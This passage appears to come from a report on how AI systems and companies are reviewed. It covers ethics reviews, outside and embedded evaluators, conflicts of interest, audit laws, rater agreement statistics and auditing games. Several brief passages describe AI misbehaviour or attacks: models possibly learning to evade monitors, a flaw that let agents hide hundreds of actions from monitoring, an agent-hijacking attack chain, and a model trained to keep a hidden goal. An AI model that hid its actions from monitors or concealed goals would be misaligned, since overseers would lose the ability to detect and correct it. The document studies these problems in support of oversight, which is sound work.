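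IEEE 7000 influences a product while it is still easy to change. However, a company can follow the whole process without publishing anything, so outsiders have no record comparable to Stanford's. The design team also has to judge its own work. A developer could sensibly use the standard to prepare for an outside review, but not to replace one.

### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some organisations to assess the effect on people's rights before they first use a high-risk AI system. The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, not on its developer. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A shop's refund agent would normally fall outside it, but the six required items still make a useful template:

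- The process in which the organisation will use the system: handling refund requests by email.
- How long and how often: every day, with a review after six months.
- The people it is likely to affect: customers, recipients of presents and anyone named in an email.
- The specific harms they face: a wrongly refused refund, a long delay or a disclosed address.
- Human oversight: staff decide every refusal and can pause the agent.
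- What happens if the harm occurs: who investigates, who pays and how customers complain.

The organisation must tell the authorities the result, but it doesn't need their approval. The list leaves out a justification for using AI in the first place and an obligation to consult the people at risk, so a shop that filled in the template would still need to deal with both.

### Axon and the University of Zurich

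Axon makes Tasers and body cameras for police. In 2022 its outside ethics board voted eight to four against a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, the company announced that it would develop such drones to protect schools. The board objected publicly, and nine members resigned within days. Axon paused the project at about the same time.

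In 2019 Axon accepted the board's advice not to put face recognition on body cameras. But the board had influence only while the company was willing to listen, and Axon stopped listening when an emergency made the product look attractive. The plan for schools also differed from the police trial the board had considered, so it needed its own review.

The Zurich case involved a university committee. Over several months, researchers from the University of Zurich used AI to write more than 1,700 comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The users did not know they were part of an experiment. In some comments the AI posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor, and in others it tailored its arguments to personal details that another model had inferred from the user's earlier posts. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in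 April 2025.

The university's ethics committee had given the researchers non-binding advice to justify their method better, to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, which prohibited undisclosed AI comments. According to the moderators, the researchers began to personalise the arguments without consulting the committee again. After the protests, the researchers decided not to publish their results, and the university said it would introduce stricter reviews.

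The researchers said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was not harmful. A human therefore approved every action, but this did not address consent, because the approvers had themselves decided to deceive the users. The refund agent's developer could make a similar mistake if it started using customers' order histories to persuade them to accept store credit instead of money. Staff might approve every message, but nobody would have reviewed the agent's new purpose.

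### Public relations, power and values

Critics say that companies use ethics reviews mainly as public relations, and some evidence supports this. Mökander and Floridi say that AstraZeneca's principles strengthen its brand, and 73% of Stanford's survey respondents thought the ESR had made public criticism of their project less likely. But a company that fears criticism may still make improvements, so checking what changed is more useful than guessing at motives.

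Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) made such a check on research papers in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*. They took 446 papers that a leading AI conference had rejected, or the authors had withdrawn, after a reviewer raised an ethical concern, and compared them with the versions the authors released later. In 217 cases the authors had changed nothing relevant to the concern, and in 153 they had mainly changed the wording. In the other 76, or 17%, they had changed their methods or procedures, for example by removing personal identifiers or adding safety tests. Authors often made concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the rejection.

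The study leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a concern, so it may underestimate the effect of the reviews. Conference reviewers also see the work when it is mostly complete, whereas the ESR reviews a proposal. Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors disclose earlier concerns when they resubmit a paper. A shop could likewise ask the refund agent's developer for all previous reviews, including any from customers who decided not to buy.

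Another objection is that reviewers usually cannot stop a project. Even at Stanford, the funder makes the final decision. A veto would solve this problem, but applicants might then hide risks from the panel. Bernstein and colleagues want the panel to coach researchers, although its members tend to act as gatekeepers. A reasonable compromise is to let managers overrule the reviewers only in writing, with reasons that the reviewers may publish. The shop could also make part of the developer's payment depend on meeting the conditions.

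Some critics also object that reviewers impose their own values. ESR members did disagree about how readily to recommend rejection, and about whether a badly designed study is an ethical problem or only a scientific one. Reviewers can also misjudge an unfamiliar field. In one case, the panel asked a researcher about plans for sharing findings about sea level with indigenous communities near the ice sheets. The researcher explained that living near the ice did not expose those communities to more sea-level change than other people, and the panel accepted the answer.

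Without a review, though, the developer decides according to their own values, which usually nobody writes down. Reviewers can reduce the problem by separating facts from values. The shop can measure whether customers who write in poor English wait longer for refunds, but deciding how much extra waiting is acceptable in return for lower costs requires a value judgment, and those customers should have a say in it. The ESR's first panels consisted of academics, and Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge the lack of community members as an obvious limitation. For the refund agent, the shop could put two customers and a member of the complaints staff on the panel and record any dissent alongside the decision.

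## Who performs the reviews, and on what terms

A panel of customers and complaints staff can judge whether the refund agent treats people fairly, but it cannot read the payment tool's code or tell whether the developer left a bad test result out of its report. Other reviewers can do both if the developer lets them. What they find depends on their skill and access, and how much of it the public learns depends on their contracts.

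### What each kind of reviewer can see

Employees see more than any other reviewers. The refund agent's developers can read every log and failed test, and they can ask a colleague why someone switched off an alert in March. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry body of the leading AI companies, says that internal teams at these companies typically assess what a model can do and how well the safeguards work, and that outsiders may confirm or add to the results. But employees depend on the company for their pay, and a team that has worked on one product for a year tends to share blind spots. A board committee has authority over managers but sees mostly what they bring to it.

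Most of the outside evaluators that AI companies use are small non-profits. CNBC reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, though its income is growing fast. In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

These evaluators usually work with the model and whatever else the company agrees to supply. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the finished model, a version called "railfree", the raw chain of thought and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company. METR took this as a good sign because it meant OpenAI's monitoring was catching such behaviour. But a later model that shows fewer faults may have improved or may have learned to evade the monitors. METR says an ordinary evaluation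 before release cannot rule out evasion, because doing so would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

Commercial reviewers range from large consultancies such as Accenture to start-ups such as Vals AI, which tests models on industry tasks and grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026. A large firm can put 20 people on a job at short notice, but it may also sell the same client other services. Certifiers, who are also commercial reviewers, mostly compare a company's procedures with a published standard, so they rely on the documents and interviews the standard calls for and may never attack the product.

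Government institutes have more freedom to choose which risks to test. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists this freedom among the reasons outside evaluation has legitimacy. Government institutes can also combine skills that few small organisations have. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped its team understand the architecture. The team later attacked the released product and found two previously unknown flaws that, under certain conditions, let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

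CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because other protections in the product blocked them. It then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, and the whole chain worked about half the time. A tester who knew only ordinary software or only language models would probably have missed this chain. However, the account comes from OpenAI itself. The agreements behind this work are also voluntary, so a company that dislikes the results can stop cooperating.

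Academics and independent researchers generally see only what any customer sees. A university researcher could order 50 lamps and send the refund agent false damage claims, but this would look like fraud to the shop. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* announced an open letter asking AI companies for legal and technical protection for research done in good faith. The refund agent's developer could offer this protection by promising not to sue or block researchers who register beforehand and return any refunds.

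Buyers of most agents cannot find results from any of these reviewers. Staufer and colleagues surveyed 30 agents and found no published internal safety results for 25 of them and no information on third-party testing for 23. Their survey predates most of the events described below, but those events concern a few large companies, and a firm that sells refund software has felt much less pressure to publish.

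### Who pays the reviewer

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors in money, free use of its models or both, though some decline. It says no payment ever depends on the results. That rules out the crudest form of influence, but an assessor may still worry about the next contract. For example, an evaluator that earned $400,000 of its $500,000 income from one developer would know that a harsh report might cost it most of its income, even if the developer never mentioned the results.

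Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite Enron as the standard warning from finance. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company while auditing its accounts, and it overlooked signs of fraud. Koivula and Tlaie also cite research that found a systematic bias in financial auditing towards conclusions that suit management, even where nobody commits fraud.

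Refusing payment makes an evaluator more independent, but not fully. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes a disclosure in which METR says that its work with unreleased models and its free computing give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. METR also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with such staff. According to MINT Research, AVERI refuses cash from the leading AI companies and their executives but accepts free model use from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

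People also move between these organisations. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI before he founded AVERI. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research and later joined OpenAI, and Jasmine Wang led a team at UK AISI before returning to OpenAI. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths. Former insiders know which records exist and which questions a company would rather avoid. But they may still own shares they cannot yet sell, and an evaluator who hopes to join the company has a reason to review it leniently.

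A strict ban on such ties would leave too few competent reviewers, so disclosure and waiting periods seem better for now. The shop could refuse any auditor who helped build the refund agent or owns part of the developer, and it could bar everyone on the audit team from taking a job with the developer for a year.

### Confidentiality and approval before publication

OpenAI has published illustrative excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors, though individual contracts may differ. The excerpts show that a company can keep a lot of control over an assessment without interfering in the tests. Assessors may use their work for research and academic publication if the use is non-commercial, discloses nothing confidential and has OpenAI's prior written approval.

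The definition of "confidential" covers unreleased models, their outputs, and anything the assessor creates or discovers by using those models. In one excerpt it also covers the terms of the agreement. Some restrictions lapse when OpenAI releases the model to the public, and another excerpt ends most confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. An assessor who discovers before release that a model sabotages its monitoring would therefore need permission to tell the public. If OpenAI kept the model for internal use, this requirement could last for years.

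OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post about its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two organizations had an informal understanding that the review would cover confidential information and not the conclusions, and METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of the review. OpenAI still had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

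Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR later assessed Claude Opus 5.5 without payment and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary. METR approved the final text.

METR considers it reasonable for companies to check reports for secrets, and they would probably share little otherwise. But an informal understanding protects the evaluator only while relations are good. A better contract would limit the company's review to named kinds of information, set a deadline and let the evaluator tell readers whenever a removal affects the conclusions. Under such a contract, the refund agent's developer could ask an auditor to withhold the exact wording of a successful attack email until the fix is in place, but it could not remove the finding that the attack worked.

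### Scope and time

Companies also influence findings by choosing what outsiders examine. In September 2026 OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to cover and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the principles is that the company should have time to fix a problem before publication. Security researchers commonly accept such delays because publishing a working attack helps criminals. But the delay needs an end date, or the company can postpone publication by not finishing the repair.

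Lack of time can limit a review's scope as much as a contract can. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra before its release. NPR reports that SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its assessment. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, states in its AEF-1 standard that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which also studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

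AEF-1 also requires evaluators to answer questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. SecureBio disclosed this kind of information, and without it nobody outside would have known about the missing days. Readers can then give less weight to a favourable result reached in four days, although the standard does not give evaluators more time.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

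An embedded evaluator works inside a developer and has continuing access to some of its staff, systems or records. OpenAI tried a small version from 21 July to 11 August 2026, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two could study internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the researchers' OpenAI laptops stayed in the building.

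The evaluators found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary in October. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose anything it removed. The pilot is good evidence that outsiders with internal access can find serious faults quickly.

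By the time the summary appeared, both leading companies had promised evaluators more access. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company and give them access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on 12 September by promising the same.

Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator a few days later. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work, and Anthropic pays for it directly. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report or who should fund them, and it says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It is also discussing pilots with METR and other non-profits, which would use their own funds.

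Accenture already had a partnership with Anthropic, announced in December 2025. The two have run a joint business group since then, and Accenture promotes Anthropic's products to other companies. A group of evaluators responded with an open letter arguing that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company it assesses. Some of the evaluators would presumably like such work themselves, but their objection seems right. If Accenture's assessors found Claude unsafe for banks, their report could reduce their colleagues' sales.

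### The October dismissals

In October OpenAI dismissed safety employees Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had violated company policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Korbak and Balesni said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed that and said it remained committed to embedding external assessors.

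In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that they had acted within the working norms of the time. They denied being the source of a leak to the news site The Information and said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Outside investigators depend on employees like Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation.

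The two accounts are partly compatible, since an employee can break a written rule while doing what the team has done for months. Whichever account is more accurate, other employees may now hesitate to answer evaluators' questions. Clear written rules on what employees may share would help both sides.

### OpenAI's November programme

On 16 November OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors. Their terms differ considerably.

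- Apollo Research: six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and study whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. They will publish two reports, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes many of the terms.
- METR: its staff will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful outputs. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed, and the two have yet to agree on the scope of a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
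- Transluce: a team will spend six weeks from early December examining whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. A longer assessment should follow in early 2027.
- Goodfire: its researchers will study the inner workings of models during training. Their main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, so this seems closer to technical consulting than to independent review.

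Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of such an agreement. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI supplies the computing, equipment and desks. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on requests for further access. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It controls the text of its report, but OpenAI may ask it to remove non-public information, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete version.

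Under its terms with Apollo, OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the company has agreed not to conceal data merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

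Conversations with staff are more restricted. Apollo may publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that the team ignored an alarm in August. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and no log shows it, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said.

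Critics said the programme fell short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that the assessors had narrow scopes and no access to Slack, the company's internal messaging system. She thought only two of the four could talk to employees. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on OpenAI's approved list. Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly.

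Mother Jones objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI had the final say on much of the investigation and set different terms for each assessor. Mother Jones discloses that its publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright. Another objection, from thezvi, is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. In the terms used earlier, these are evaluations of models and tests, and the company still lacks an audit.

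OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees outside the approved list and request official statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

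The critics are right on the main point, because Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Still, the November terms improve on earlier ones. METR and Redwood could not disclose what OpenAI had removed from their summer report, but Apollo and Transluce can explain how removals affect their conclusions. Anthropic has promised broader access to an assessor with commercial ties to it, while OpenAI has given narrower access to assessors that mostly lack such ties. Neither company has yet announced an arrangement that gives broad access to a financially independent assessor.

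### What laws and agreements require

All these arrangements depend on the companies' consent, though a few laws are starting to change this. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also links its programme to an accord it signed at the White House.

| Measure | What it provides for | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that sign must bring in qualified independent evaluators for the riskiest models, with some exceptions | Published in July 2025; the EU can enforce the underlying duties from August 2026 |
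| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An assessment before sale that the system meets the Act's requirements | From December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly independent audit of compliance and a published summary, for developers with revenue above $500 million | Signed in July 2026; audits from January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | A framework for independent verification organisations | Signed in September 2026 |
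| California AB 1405 | A state registry of AI auditors | Signed in September 2026 |
| White House accord | A voluntary commitment to work with an outside auditor or evaluator | Signed on 29 September 2026 |

EU law recommends outside evaluators but does not require them, according to NPR. The code, which is voluntary, sets out when independent assessments are required, according to Koivula and Tlaie. Companies that sign it accept that duty, while others must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act.

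For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including hiring, the provider assesses its own system. Outside bodies are involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as medical devices, that already need outside approval. A company that sells a hiring agent could therefore complete the legal procedure without any outsider examining the agent.

California's two laws deal with the supply of reviewers. In 2025 the policy non-profit Fathom proposed that governments license independent verification organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. A bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would also use them. A Fortune commentary (2026) argues that the bill matters because it would create a market for independent verification and draw engineers and auditors into it. Fathom helped to draft the bill, so its enthusiasm is weaker evidence than a disinterested observer's.

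Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House accord. President Trump called it "morally binding", meaning that nobody can enforce it in court. The accord doesn't specify what the auditor should see or whether the public should learn the result, so a company could satisfy the wording with a short, private review.

Courts can sometimes obtain information that voluntary programmes do not. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The state has yet to prove this, but a party to a lawsuit can usually ask a judge to order the release of relevant documents, whereas Apollo and Transluce have to ask OpenAI for them.

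### New York City's hiring-tool law

A legal requirement to commission audits can produce very few audits. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly independent bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit summaries from 18 and the required notices from 13.

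The law applies only when a tool plays a large enough part in the decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An employer with no published audit therefore hasn't necessarily broken the law. It may use no such tool, may have concluded that the law doesn't apply, or may be ignoring it. Wright and colleagues could not tell these cases apart from outside, and job applicants can't either.

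Enforcement did little to resolve this. In 2025 the New York State Comptroller audited the city agency that enforces the law. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

Illinois has avoided part of the problem, because its $500 million revenue threshold is much harder to dispute than a tool's influence on a decision. Enforcement could still be weak. A public list of the companies that must commission an audit, with a link to each summary, would let anyone see which summaries are missing.

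### Certificates for auditors and agents

A law that requires an audit also has to settle who is competent to perform one. In 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for organisations that certify companies against an earlier standard, ISO/IEC 42001. The requirements include impartiality and auditors' knowledge of AI. The earlier standard covers how a company manages AI, such as who is responsible for risks and how the company reviews them.

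If the refund agent's developer held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the shop would know that the developer had a system for managing AI risks, but not whether the payment tool accepted any bank account. The certificate is most useful as a reason to expect the developer to keep records and investigate complaints.

AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, is a standard for agents themselves. It covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. An outside auditor checks the developer's controls, and testers attack the agent at least every three months. The company also arranges insurance for agents, which gives it a financial reason to care whether the tests predict losses. But it also gains from having more certified customers, so a buyer has reason to ask for the test results as well as the certificate.

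For the refund agent, AIUC-1 would be more informative than ISO/IEC 42001, because its testers would try to steal money through the agent. The shop should check which version of the agent the testers attacked and whether they tried to send payments to outside accounts. Neither scheme has been in use long enough to show whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

### Separating payment from the audited company

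Even a competent auditor has a reason to be lenient if the audited company can hire someone else next year. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, expects evaluators that depend on the large AI companies for revenue to "start rubber-stamping stuff". Under the main proposals, the industry would still pay for audits, but individual companies would no longer choose their auditors.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund to which each leading AI company would contribute a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05%. Based on the spending figures they used in 2025, that would be about $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, decide which assessors were qualified, and select and pay them. Assessors would rotate after a set period and have a protected way to report interference.

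Brundage has raised a simpler rule, under which the audited company pays for the audit but does not choose the auditor. This requires a body to assign auditors, but no large fund. Someone has to appoint that body, and companies could gain influence over either a fund or an assigning body by financing it. Government money would avoid that influence. But *Frontier AI Auditing* warns against relying entirely on governments to have the technical expertise and to keep up with the companies, and a government's priorities can change after an election.

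Independent funding also doesn't let an evaluator see more than the company agrees to show. Adding a legal right of access to records and staff to the current rules would probably do more than adding a new source of money. METR has already raised funds elsewhere, but it cannot make a company open its systems.

Small developers could copy the payment model more easily than large ones. Suppose 40 shops use the same refund agent and each pays $500 a year into a joint account. Their trade association could use the $20,000 to choose and pay an auditor, who would report to the shops and the developer at the same time. The shops could also write into their contracts that the auditor may see the payment log, and the developer would find this hard to refuse if they asked together.

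## How reliable reviewers are, human and automated

Suppose the trade association hires two auditors with no ties to the developer to examine the refund agent. They could still be wrong, so the association needs to know whether they reach the same conclusions from the same evidence and whether they find the faults that exist. Auditors can agree and still miss a fault. If neither checks which bank accounts the payment tool accepts, both will wrongly conclude that payments are secure.

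### Cohen's kappa

The association gives both auditors the same 100 refund decisions and asks them to flag the doubtful ones. Each auditor flags 20, and 10 decisions appear on both lists. They therefore disagree on 20 decisions and agree on 80, the 10 they both flagged and the 70 they both passed.

However, two people who flagged decisions at random would also agree often, because both would pass most of them. If each flags 20%, chance alone would lead both to flag 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the decisions and both to pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, for a total agreement of 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement on chance the reviewers achieve:

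kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. In this example, each auditor passed half of the decisions that the other flagged, so the shop's list of doubtful refunds would depend heavily on which auditor it hired.

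Raw agreement is even more misleading when faults are rare. If two auditors each flag two of 100 decisions, with no overlap, they still agree on 96, but kappa is slightly below zero. Serious faults in agents are usually rare, so a buyer learns little from an audit report that gives only a percentage of agreement.

### Psychiatrists rating chatbot replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about suicide, psychosis, addiction and other problems. After spending 90 minutes going through the rating scales and practising together, the psychiatrists scored each reply from one to five on eight qualities, without knowing which of four AI models had written it.

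Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies rather than from differences between raters and random error. By a common guideline, anything below 0.40 is poor. The results ranged from 0.087, for how clearly a reply stated the chatbot's limits, to 0.295, for active listening.

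The interviews explain much of the disagreement about limits. One psychiatrist gave a high mark only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and so gave 332 of the 360 replies a two. Another was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The second psychiatrist gave 170 replies a four, and the first gave 163 of those a two, so averaging their marks gives those 163 replies a three, which neither psychiatrist thought was right.

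Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed about values and that better measurement would not resolve this, which seems only partly right. Whether every reply must mention that it comes from an AI is a value judgement, but someone can settle that before the rating starts. Reviewers who dislike the rule can still apply it, and three of them would rarely disagree about the factual question of whether a reply mentions it. Reviewers of the refund agent would probably agree more if the shop asked them whether each refusal gave a reason and offered a way to reach staff than if it asked whether the agent treated the customer fairly.

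The low coefficients may also overstate the disagreement. If most replies are of similar quality, there is little real variation for the raters to agree about, and the coefficient falls even when their marks are close. The psychiatrists' average deviation was only about half a point on the five-point scale. But it was larger for replies about hallucinations and suicide, where a mistake could do the most harm, than for replies about attention deficit disorder.

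Clinicians agreed much better, at about 0.77, in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), which checks a safety test for chatbots against human ratings. Their ratings included "best practice", "suboptimal" and "high potential for harm", which are closer to a reviewer's decision than a mark out of five for empathy. The studies also differ in other ways, so the simpler categories may not explain the whole gap.

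In that study, GPT-4o, a language model, also rated the same conversations. Its agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81, about as high as the clinicians' agreement with one another. In 61 of 1,350 comparisons (4.5%), it gave a milder rating than a clinician who saw high potential for harm. The comparisons include many harmless replies, so the model must have missed more than 4.5% of the dangerous ones.

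Judging models can also score too high. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) reports that their scores broadly followed human ratings of 1,000 conversations but were inflated. A shop might use such a judge to choose between two versions of the refund agent, but it shouldn't rely on the scores to decide whether either is good enough.

### The AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades nine AI companies on their safety practices. For the summer edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, and seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. Each expert graded only areas within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades. Anthropic came first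 with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Mistral came last with 0.33.

The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't measure how much the experts agreed. A score of 2.0 could mean that every expert gave a C, or that half gave an A and half an F. Plausible disagreement among the experts probably couldn't change whether Anthropic or Mistral ranks higher, but it might change the order of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If all seven experts graded every area and one of them lowered all of OpenAI's grades from B to D, OpenAI's score would fall by 0.29, enough to put it behind Google DeepMind.

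Changes in grades over time are also uncertain. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C between the winter and summer editions, but the panel also gained a new member, which may explain some of the drop. Confidentiality presumably lets the experts grade frankly, and the institute could preserve it while publishing the highest and lowest grade in each area without names.

### Estimating how many faults reviewers missed

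Experts can agree perfectly and still all be wrong. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' judgement predicted suicide risk only marginally better than chance. Measuring how much reviewers miss requires comparing their findings with a complete list of the faults that exist, and nobody has such a list.

One way round this is a capture-recapture estimate, which biologists use to count wild animals. *Context Engineering* (2026), a guide to working with AI, credits Eick and colleagues with applying the method to software inspections. Suppose two reviewers examine the refund agent separately. The first finds 12 faults and the second finds 10, with 6 on both lists, so together they have found 16.

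The second reviewer found six of the first reviewer's 12 faults, or half. If she also found about half of all the faults in the agent, her 10 faults imply a total of about 20. The general formula is the product of the two reviewers' totals divided by the number of faults both found, here 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the reviewers found 16 different faults, so they missed about four.

*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) sets out the counts that the method needs, which are the faults that only the first inspector found (here six), those that only the second found (four), and those that both found (six). Reviewers have to write their lists before they talk to each other, because after a joint meeting nobody can tell who would have found what. Someone must also decide which findings describe the same fault. One reviewer may write that the payment tool accepts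 any account, and the other that a thief could redirect a refund. With six shared faults, the estimate of missed faults is four, but it rises to seven if a stricter reader counts five shared faults and falls to about two if a more lenient reader counts seven.

More reviewers make the estimate steadier. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable results, which is more than most small products will get.

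The formula also assumes that the faults one reviewer finds are no easier for the other to find than the rest. In practice, reviewers with similar training look in similar places. Suppose the refund agent has eight more faults in the way it stores notes about customers, and both reviewers miss them because neither has examined an agent with long-term memory before. Their lists don't change, so the estimate is still 20, but the agent has 28 faults and they have missed 12. When reviewers notice the same obvious faults, their lists also overlap more, which lowers the estimate further. Two auditors from the same firm might therefore produce a reassuringly low estimate with little justification.

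Shared evidence, like shared training, can lead reviewers to make the same mistakes. All seven experts on the AI Safety Index worked from evidence that the institute's staff had assembled. If the staff overlooked an incident, all seven could easily have overlooked it too.

Very different reviewers cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. If a fraud investigator finds 12 faults, a software engineer finds 10 and only two match, the formula gives a total of 60. If none match, it requires dividing by zero. *Context Engineering* describes an AI tool that caught almost none of the false citations and arithmetic errors in a text it had produced, while a separate auditing tool caught almost all of them. No estimate was possible, but the auditing tool was obviously worth using. A developer should choose reviewers with different skills to find more faults, and treat an estimate from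 similar reviewers as a rough minimum.

### Auditing games

If someone plants the faults in a system, they know in advance how many there are to find. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a particular flaw, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues proposed this way of testing audits in 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a goal and keep it secret. Techzine reports that four independent research teams looked for the goal without knowing what it was, and three found it. The teams' methods included studying activity inside the model, manipulating prompts and analysing its fine-tuning data.

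The result is encouraging, but with only four teams, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The experiment is also hard to repeat, because auditors can't play again once they know the answer and few people have the necessary skills. Players in such a game also have good reason to think there is something to find, so they may search longer than they would when auditing an ordinary product.

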